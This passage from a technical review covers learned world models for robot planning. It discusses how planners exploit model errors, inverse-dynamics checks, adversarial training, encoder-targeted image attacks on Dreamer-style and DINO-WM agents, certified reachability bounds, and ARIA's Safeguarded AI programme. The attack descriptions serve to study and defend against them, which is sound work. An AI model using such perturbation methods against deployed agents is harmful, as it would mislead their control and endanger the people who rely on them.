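| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look good. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A score that measured how far the actions fell outside the recorded range did slightly better on Wall, at up to 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 on Cube.

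Keeping the actions within that range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on the other two tasks. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been out of range, so most of the errors there came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

A model that misleads a planner can still be useful for judging plans from other sources. *CriticJEPA* found that a frozen model's rankings were uninformative for plans found by gradient search on that model. The same model could tell good plans from bad ones when they came from a separate generator, which knew the goal and had not optimised its plans against the model's errors.

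### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues repair the planner with an inverse-dynamics model, a second network that infers the action connecting two consecutive latent states. They apply it to the states that the world model predicts for a plan. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the predicted states are inconsistent with the plan.

Two states at the ends of a block of five actions can't identify the individual actions. An agent that moves 1 unit and then stops for four steps ends up in the same place as one that moves 0.2 units five times. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to infer the individual actions did no better than predicting their mean, while one that inferred only their sum explained 96% of its variation. The check therefore compares sums:

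$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the inverse-dynamics network, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $r$ is the average mismatch. The ratio of standard deviations over the current candidates puts $r$ on the same scale as the predicted cost, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If a bad plan has a predicted cost of 2 and a good one has 5, the planner picks the good plan only if the bad plan's penalty is more than 3 higher than the good plan's.

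The table gives the success rates of the final plans. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average plan, but the success rates are for a sampled plan.

| Planner | Task and world model | Success alone | Success with the check | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| CEM | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| CEM | Reacher, LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
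| MPPI | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| MPPI | Cube, LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| CEM | Cube, LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| CEM | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| CEM | PushT, LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| CEM | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| MPPI | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| CEM | PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| CEM | PushT, DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| CEM | PointMaze, DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

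The check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Its small effect on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, makes sense because joint torques don't simply add up over a block. The check lowered success for five of the six planners with low rates, and Tian and colleagues recommend not using it on those. But measuring the adversarial rate requires executing every intermediate plan, which takes 1,500 trials for 50 problems with 30 iterations each. That is feasible in a simulator but may be impractical on a real robot.

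The planner can also begin to exploit the check, since the inverse-dynamics network is a learned model too. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 without it. On Cube, success with the check rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82.

### Wrong labels in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's high adversarial rate on Wall to a mistake in the dataset. DINO-WM receives the agent's stored position as well as the camera image. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so the positions it predicted changed by half the true distance, though its validation loss was normal. If a planner relied on the position alone, it would command 10 units of action to travel 10 units, and the agent would travel 20.

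Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised CEM's success rate to 0.82 and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached a success rate of only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems. Most of the failures on Wall therefore came from wrong labels, which do not explain the cases on Cube and Reacher.

Worst-case planning does not specifically protect against this kind of error. Uehara and Sun's uncertainty set contains models that stay close to the nominal model on the recorded transitions, and here the records are wrong. A model with the correct positions would disagree with nearly every recorded transition in which the agent moved. A tight set would therefore exclude the true environment, and the worst-case value would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

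An ensemble has a similar weakness, because predictors that learn from the same wrong labels can make the same errors. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, success on Wall reached only 0.61. The round-trip check also learned from those labels, but it tests whether a plan's actions fit its predicted states, and the oversized actions apparently did not fit.

### Adversarial training for accuracy

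Agrawal and colleagues try to remove such errors by training the predictor $f_\theta$ on inputs that an adversary has perturbed to maximise its error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,a,z')\sim D}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\ \lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\ a+\delta_a) - z' \big\rVert^2$$

The two limits cap how much any single component of the latent state and the action can change. Agrawal and colleagues set them to a fraction of the components' typical spread.

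A single gradient step approximates the inner maximum. The attack starts from a random point within the limits, moves each component by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that raises the error, and cuts any component that exceeds its limit back to that limit. If the error rises steadily in one direction, a component has a 62.5% chance of reaching its limit and on average gets to about 86% of it. The method takes twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

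The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials, with replanning during each trial. Online training, Agrawal and colleagues' other method, runs the planner's action sequences in the simulator and trains the world model on the results.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Gradient planner, online training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
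| PushT | 76 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 98 | 88 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 96 | 80 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | 76 | not tested | 66 |

Adversarial training raised the gradient planner's success rate on all four tasks by more than two standard errors, and let it match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. With LeWM, it raised the success rate from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall. An earlier version of the paper also measured prediction errors directly. On PushT, the original model's errors were larger on the planner's trajectories than on expert ones, but after adversarial training they were no longer larger.

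It is less clear how much of this comes from the adversary. Agrawal and colleagues varied the sizes of the two perturbations on Wall and found no consistent effect on success over a wide range that included zero for both. With both at zero, the method is ordinary further training on the same data, so their result, taken literally, means that further training alone would have helped about as much on this task. In Tian and colleagues' comparison with the original labels, ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, which suggests otherwise, but that comparison covered a single task and used CEM without replanning.

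### Stronger attacks

A more thorough attack takes two or three gradient steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained models with each version of the attack. Their earlier paper also reports success when the planner searches only once and executes the whole plan. The figures are percentages.

| Attack during training | PointMaze, replanning | PointMaze, single plan | Wall, replanning | Wall, single plan |
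|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 94 | 70 | 94 | 34 |
| Two steps | 96 | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Three steps | 94 | 78 | 94 | 14 |

With replanning, the attacks led to nearly the same success. With a single plan, the stronger attacks did somewhat better on PointMaze and much worse on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the extra steps aren't worth the computation. They don't report how much prediction error each attack found, so the comparison can't show how close the one-step attack came to the maximum error.

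Even the exact maximum would not be a worst-case value, because the adversary searches for inputs on which the prediction is inaccurate, and its loss contains no goal, reward or policy. It treats an error that makes a plan look better the same as one that makes it look worse. RAMBO's adversary, by contrast, trains the model to lower the policy's value. Agrawal and colleagues train a single model to be accurate in a small region around each recorded transition. Its predictions further away can still be too optimistic, so its predicted cost is not an upper bound on the true cost.

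*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) targets the comparison between actions more directly, by adding training that compares the recorded action with alternatives. It reports lower planning errors in the real environment than with prediction training alone. This method also improves accuracy without computing a worst case.

### Does the next state stay the same?

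Agrawal and colleagues' objective changes the state and the action but keeps the recorded next state as the target, even though a different action usually leads to a different next state. For example, an agent that starts at 0 and moves by 1 arrives at 1. If the start is changed to 0.1 and the move to 1.1, the agent arrives at 1.2, but the training target is still 1.

Small perturbations can be harmless despite this. Suppose the displacement always equals the action, the recorded actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model predicts a displacement of $wa$, so that $w = 1$ is correct. If the adversary can change only the action, by up to $\epsilon$, the loss for $w$ between 0 and 1 is

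$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((1-w)\,|a| + w\,\epsilon\big)^2\Big]$$

For any $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, the minimum is at $w = 1$, so the model learns the correct rule even though its targets are wrong. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, the minimum is at about $w = 0.36$. When $\epsilon$ is two-thirds or more, the minimum is at $w = 0$, and the model predicts that actions have no effect.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that only large perturbations caused problems. On Wall, success was stable when the perturbations of the visual latent state were at most 0.2 standard deviations, but perturbations of 0.5 or 1.0 could lower it significantly. They suggest that large perturbations change what the latent state represents, which would mean that the old target no longer applies.

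Smaller perturbations could still do harm where outcomes change abruptly. If a recorded agent passes just inside the edge of a door, a small shift would put it in front of the wall, but the training target would still place it on the other side. The model would then learn that an agent can pass through the wall beside the door, which is the kind of error that a planner exploits. However, the perturbations apply to latent states, so it is hard to know how often they correspond to such a shift.

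This method cannot correct the labels in the Wall data either, because it trains the model towards the same targets. The 34% success rate for a single plan on Wall may partly reflect this. Replanning after every block gives the planner a chance to correct an overshoot.

### Is CEM robust to model errors?

Researchers often treat CEM as the safer planner, although Tian and colleagues' results seem to contradict this view. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) uses CEM on the grounds that it copes with compounding errors, while gradient planners are sensitive to model inaccuracies. Agrawal and colleagues warn that gradient planning can produce adversarial action sequences, and their original model did better with CEM on all four tasks above.

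However, the two papers mostly tested different things. Agrawal and colleagues' first example of the gap between the model and the simulator comes from PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a maze. When Tian and colleagues tested CEM on the same task with the same family of models, it solved all 50 problems. The failures they found were on Wall, Cube and Reacher.

Replanning accounts for much of the remaining difference. In Agrawal and colleagues' current results, the agent observes the real state and plans again, which can correct an earlier mistake. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM did well on Wall with replanning. Its success rate was 0.88 after the second plan, and the check added only 0.01. The released settings for that test also stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. Replanning did not remove the problem on Cube, where the check raised the success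 rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

In a footnote to the earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues report a 32% success rate for a single CEM search on Wall, similar to the 39% that Tian and colleagues obtained after 30 iterations. DINO-WM's own paper had reported 74%. Agrawal and colleagues could not explain the difference and used the higher figure. A long search may have caused the low success rate in both cases.

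CEM therefore seems to exploit errors more slowly than a gradient planner, but it still exploits them. *Mind the Gap*, cited in CriticJEPA, also found that CEM exploited the upper level of a two-level model when it searched over longer stretches of action.

### Attacks on the camera image

In two studies from 2026, an attacker with full knowledge of a world model's weights slightly changes the camera image the model receives. The environment stays the same.

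In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn policies inside a latent model, on 20 simulated control tasks. Attacks aimed at the agent's value estimates, latent states or predicted dynamics could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at its choice of action. Perturbations early in a run, or in many frames, were especially harmful. Defences such as compressing or smoothing the image recovered little of the lost performance once the attacker took them into account.

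Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, designed an attack that makes the encoder's output for one state resemble its output for another. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used it on a Dreamer-style model that was comparing two action sequences, one suited to the real state and one to the state the attack imitated. After the attack, the model ranked the wrong sequence higher in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task.

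They also prove that a better predictor cannot make up for a fragile encoder. If an altered image of an agent beside a wall and an altered image of one in an open room produce the same latent state, the predictor must give the same result for moving right in both places. The actual results differ, so the prediction is wrong in at least one. In their experiments, adversarially training the predictor gave little or no protection against these attacks and lowered performance on clean images. The version of DINO-WM they attacked already had an adversarially trained predictor, apparently produced with Agrawal and colleagues' method.

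Training the encoder worked much better. Rathbun and colleagues used an existing method called FARE, which trains the encoder to give an altered image the same latent state as the original. The attack on the Dreamer-style model then succeeded in only 7% to 15% of cases, and planning with DINO-WM and LeWM recovered almost completely. Keeping the original latent state as the target is justified here because changing a few pixel values does not move the robot, whereas in Agrawal and colleagues' method a changed action can lead to a different state.

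A robust encoder does not correct errors in the model's dynamics. Tian and colleagues' planners received unaltered images, and their plans failed because the model mispredicted the effects of actions. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with a perfect encoder, a model that is accurate on every clean state and action is also accurate under attack. But a planner's search can still find states and actions on which the model is wrong even without an attack.

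## Bounds computed without relying on an adversary

The value an adversary reaches is only an upper bound on the worst-case value. A proof gives a lower bound by showing that no model in the uncertainty set can push the policy's value below some figure. If an attack reaches 7 and a proof rules out anything below 4, the worst-case value lies between 4 and 7, so the inner optimisation error is at most 3. A longer search or a better proof may narrow this range.

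Whether a gap of 3 matters depends on the worst-case value required. The bounds already show that the policy meets a requirement of 3 and fails a requirement of 8. Only a requirement between 4 and 7 needs more work to settle.

A proved bound is also safer to optimise. Let $L(\pi)$ be a proved lower bound on the worst-case value $W(\pi)$, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $L$, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be the maximin policy. Then

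$$W(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi^\dagger) \;=\; W(\pi^\dagger) - \big[W(\pi^\dagger) - L(\pi^\dagger)\big]$$

The loss is at most the gap between the maximin policy's worst-case value and its proved bound, however loose the bounds on other policies are. In the earlier example, policies A, B and C had worst-case values of 5, 3 and −10, and the search picked C. Suppose the proved bounds are 1, 2.5 and −30. The search then picks B, which is easier to verify than A but 2 points worse. It can't pick C, because no valid bound for C exceeds −10.

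### Dual bounds

For a rectangular uncertainty set, a lower bound can come from the dual of the robust Bellman update, which replaces the minimisation over models with a maximisation over a single number. Suppose the adversary may choose any next-state distribution within a total variation distance $r$ of the nominal one, $\hat p$. Let $V$ be the value of the next state and $v_{\min}$ its lowest possible value. For any cap $\alpha \ge v_{\min}$,

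$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big] - r\,(\alpha - v_{\min})$$

The proof first caps the values at $\alpha$, which cannot raise their average. Moving at most $r$ of the probability then lowers that average by at most $r$ times the range of the capped values. The choice of $\alpha$ that gives the largest lower bound gives the exact minimum.

In the earlier example, a risky action led to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and $r = 0.2$ gave a worst case of 7. An adversary that stops early, after moving only 0.1 of the probability, reports 8. A dual calculation that stops early, at $\alpha = 8$, gives $7.2 - 1.6 = 5.6$. Both are wrong, but the second errs on the safe side. (ROMI's proof uses a dual formula of this type for a different distance.)

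Repeating the update bounds the policy's whole worst-case value only if the values on the right-hand side are proved bounds, which a trained critic's estimates are not. The method also needs a rectangular set, which the offline problem doesn't provide.

### Passing bounds through a network

A neural network has no short formula for its lowest output over a range of inputs, but a program can bound the output by working through the layers. Interval arithmetic calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value from the ranges in the layer before. This is fast but ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other.

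Suppose a state $x$ lies between −1 and 1, a controller applies $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The true next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated, so it adds ±1 to ±0.5 and gets ±1.5. After 10 steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

Linear bounds avoid this by recording each quantity as a linear function of the original input plus a margin. Here $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, which is exact. Margins appear where the network is nonlinear. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$, so the neuron adds a margin of 0.5. CROWN, a widely used method, derives linear bounds by working backwards from the network's output, which usually gives smaller margins than working forwards.

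### Proofs about a Bayesian network's predictions

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) applies such bounds to planning in a learned model. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights. Reach-avoid is the property that the agent reaches a goal within a set time without entering an unsafe region. An earlier version, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), bounds the probability that a given policy satisfies this property. The 2023 paper also searches for policies with a high bound.

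The method divides the state space into small cells and works backwards from the last time step. Cells in the goal get a bound of 1 and unsafe cells get 0. For any other cell, the program samples weight settings, widens each into a small box, and encloses every next state that the cell, the box and a limited amount of noise could produce. A box counts as good if the whole enclosure lies in cells whose bound is at least $v$. The new bound is $v$, times the total probability of the good boxes, times about 0.96 to allow for noise beyond that limit in four dimensions. If $v$ is 0.9 and the good boxes have a total probability of 0.8, the cell's bound is 0.69.

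Wicker and colleagues tested this on a point mass moving around obstacles in a plane, with two position and two velocity variables. The model had one hidden layer of 50 units. The table compares policies from ordinary learning with policies synthesised to maximise the bound.

| Obstacle layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average proved bound | Share of states with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
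| v1 | Learned | 0.79 | 0.21 | 64% |
| v1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.79 | 81% |
| v2 | Learned | 0.81 | 0.19 | 48% |
| v2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.82 | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.71 | 91% |

The gap between the simulated success rate and the proved bound overstates how loose the bound is, because the bound is averaged over all states, while the simulated runs apparently started from one place. Still, the proofs for learned policies covered little of the state space. On Zigzag, states with a positive bound had an average bound of 0.98. Since the noise allowance alone lowers the bound by 4% per step, most of those states were probably in the goal or right next to it. A state 10 steps from the goal can have a bound of at most about 0.67 under this allowance, even if everything else goes perfectly.

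The bounds are loose partly because of how they are calculated. For smaller networks with 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 0.81 with one layer to 0.62 with three, although the models fitted about equally well. Taking more samples of the weights raised the three-layer average to 0.87.

Proving the bounds for a 50-step horizon took six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and synthesising a policy took eight hours. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 30 cells per variable, four variables need 810,000 cells, and the 17 variables of HalfCheetah would need about $10^{25}$. Wicker and colleagues obtained a bound of about 0.5 in a 48-dimensional version of the task, but only for a single step at a time.

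These bounds also differ from worst-case planning because they average over the model's weights, whereas the maximin problem takes a minimum. The average also redraws the weights at every step. Suppose some plausible models predict a sideways drift of 0.1 units per step to the left, and others predict the same drift to the right. Under either fixed model, the agent is 5 units off course after 50 steps. If the direction is redrawn at each step, the drifts mostly cancel and the typical deviation is 0.7 units, so the calculated risk of hitting an obstacle 2 units away would be fairly low.

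An overconfident model can also inflate the proven bound. On layout v1, fitting the weights with a less compute-intensive method nearly doubled the learned policy's average bound, from 0.21 to 0.40, while success rose only from 0.79 to 0.83. Wicker and colleagues explain that this method tends to underestimate uncertainty.

### Faster reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works forwards from a set of starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the basic step as computing a set that is easy to compute and guaranteed to contain every possible next state. Repeating the step produces a tube that contains every trajectory from the starting set. This avoids dividing the whole state space into cells, but the excess in each set accumulates over the steps.

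*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) made the calculation fast enough to run inside a planner. Their method keeps the linear form from one step to the next, so errors like the one with $x$ and $u$ don't build up. For a network with three hidden layers of 96 units and a horizon of 10 steps, their program was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger.

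The test on a simulated arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables brackets how far the hand's position could vary over 100 steps when the joint velocities are uncertain by up to 0.1 radians per second. Random sampling gives an inner estimate, since every sampled position is reachable, and the proof gives an outer one.

| Method | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
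| 100,000 random samples | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| Proof, starting set kept whole | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| Proof, starting set in 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The true horizontal range is therefore between 0.48 and 0.74. Much of the remaining gap may be due to the sampling. If the hand's position were a sum of 10 independent, uniformly distributed errors, the most extreme of 100,000 samples would typically reach only about 70% of the true extreme, because all 10 errors are rarely large in the same direction at once. An adversary that followed the gradient would reach that extreme directly. A trained adversary can therefore complement the proof by raising the lower bound and narrowing the gap.

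In a larger test, with six linked quadrotors and 72 state variables, the proof took 0.2 seconds for 100 steps, and its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as large as the sampled ones. That test appears to use known equations of motion, so it provides little evidence about learned models of that size.

The bounds were looser over longer horizons. For a learned step-by-step model of one quadrotor, the ratio of proved volume to sampled volume rose from 1.3 at the original horizon to 1.9 at a horizon five times as long. For a neural controller acting in continuous time, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6. Those are medians over the runs with finite bounds, and in 42% of the runs the bound became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts cut the ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24%.

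Shen and Chou also trained models and controllers to have small reachable sets, which made the proven bounds much tighter but slightly reduced accuracy. Their planner penalizes plans whose reachable sets are too large or touch an unsafe region. It succeeded more often than an ordinary planner under large disturbances. In a hardware test they describe as qualitative, it ran about 10 times a second on a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block.

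### From the learned model to the real environment

Shen and Chou's guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. If the model's predictions are wrong but have high confidence, the proof gives a tight set around the wrong states. For the model trained on the wrong labels in the Wall data, even a perfect reachability proof would have enclosed positions that the agent would overshoot.

A proof about reality needs a limit on the model's error as well. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and each step can multiply an existing error by at most $K$. After $T$ steps, the error is at most

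$$\varepsilon\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{T-1})$$

The table gives this limit for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps.

| Amplification per step, $K$ | Limit on the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 |

With $K = 1.1$, keeping the limit at 0.5 would require one-step errors below 0.0004. Observing the real state every five steps would also help by limiting the error between observations to 0.06. A controller that pulls the system back towards its planned path lowers $K$.

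The harder requirement is that $\varepsilon$ must hold wherever the policy goes, which a low average error on held-out data doesn't establish. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set an error margin that new cases exceed only with a chosen probability. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, learn the reachable set directly from recorded trajectories, with a similar statistical limit on the chance of leaving out a reachable state. Such limits can be reliable for new cases that resemble the calibration data, but a planner that searches for favourable errors produces cases unlike that data.

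None of these methods gives a useful lower bound for the uncertainty set that Uehara and Sun define. Such a bound would have to hold for every network that fits the data well enough, and those networks don't form a small box of weights.

### What guaranteed-safe AI requires

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind as a basis for deploying powerful AI. It argues that testing can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. Its alternative has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

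"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give. Most of the models in adversarial training are trained black-box simulators, which rank one step above having no model at all. Higher levels call for causal models that human experts have fully audited, or models that have been formally verified against the laws of physics. Where people's behaviour is too complex to predict, the model may list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification for each, as worst-case planning does with other uncertainties.

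Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, from 0 to 10, and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would eventually cover every input, at level 7 perhaps guided by adversarial gradients |
| 8 | Also states how much a finite search has left uncovered |
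| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to check |

A gradient adversary like RAMBO's can stop at a local minimum, so it would reach level 7 only if combined with a search that eventually tries everything. It can still refute a claim that a policy meets its specification. If the specification requires a failure rate below 1% in every permitted model, one permitted model with a rate of 3% disproves the claim, and anyone can check that model without trusting the adversary that found it. Such stress tests can also save hours of verification on a policy that would have failed.

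Learned search can help find the proof, as long as a separate method checks it. One example is a neural certificate, a network that computes a single number from the state. If that number falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting point, the system is stable. Training can find a candidate, an adversary can look for states where the number rises, and those states then become new training examples. But the guarantee comes from a separate check that covers every state, for instance using the linear bounds described above.

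### Objections to feasibility

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a 1% chance of error per step and 50 steps, this lower bound is about 61%. The reply is correct, but a guarantee that accounts for model error can quickly become too weak to use.

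Their second reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that accurate prediction is possible. This seems weaker to us than the first reply, because an agent can succeed by observing and correcting as it goes, without a model that predicts the whole course of events, and any model it does have may be impossible to audit. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

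Verification is also very laborious, even for simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work, and suggest training AI systems that interact only with a theorem prover, which would give them little opportunity to cause harm. Defining "harm" is difficult, but they point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, and that narrow tasks, such as preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens, need only narrow specifications.

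### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest test of these ideas described in this report, and has committed £59 million to it. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

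ARIA has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the first-round projects are continuing.

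In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting AI agents produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs. She cites an earlier American programme in which verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. For neural networks that control physical systems, she concedes that direct proofs may be intractable and proposes neural certificates instead.

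Starting with software avoids much of the difficulty with learned dynamics, because the rules of a programming language are known exactly rather than estimated from data. Success with software would make proofs easier to produce, but it would not provide the limit on a world model's error that is still missing. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its 2026 funding call had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.
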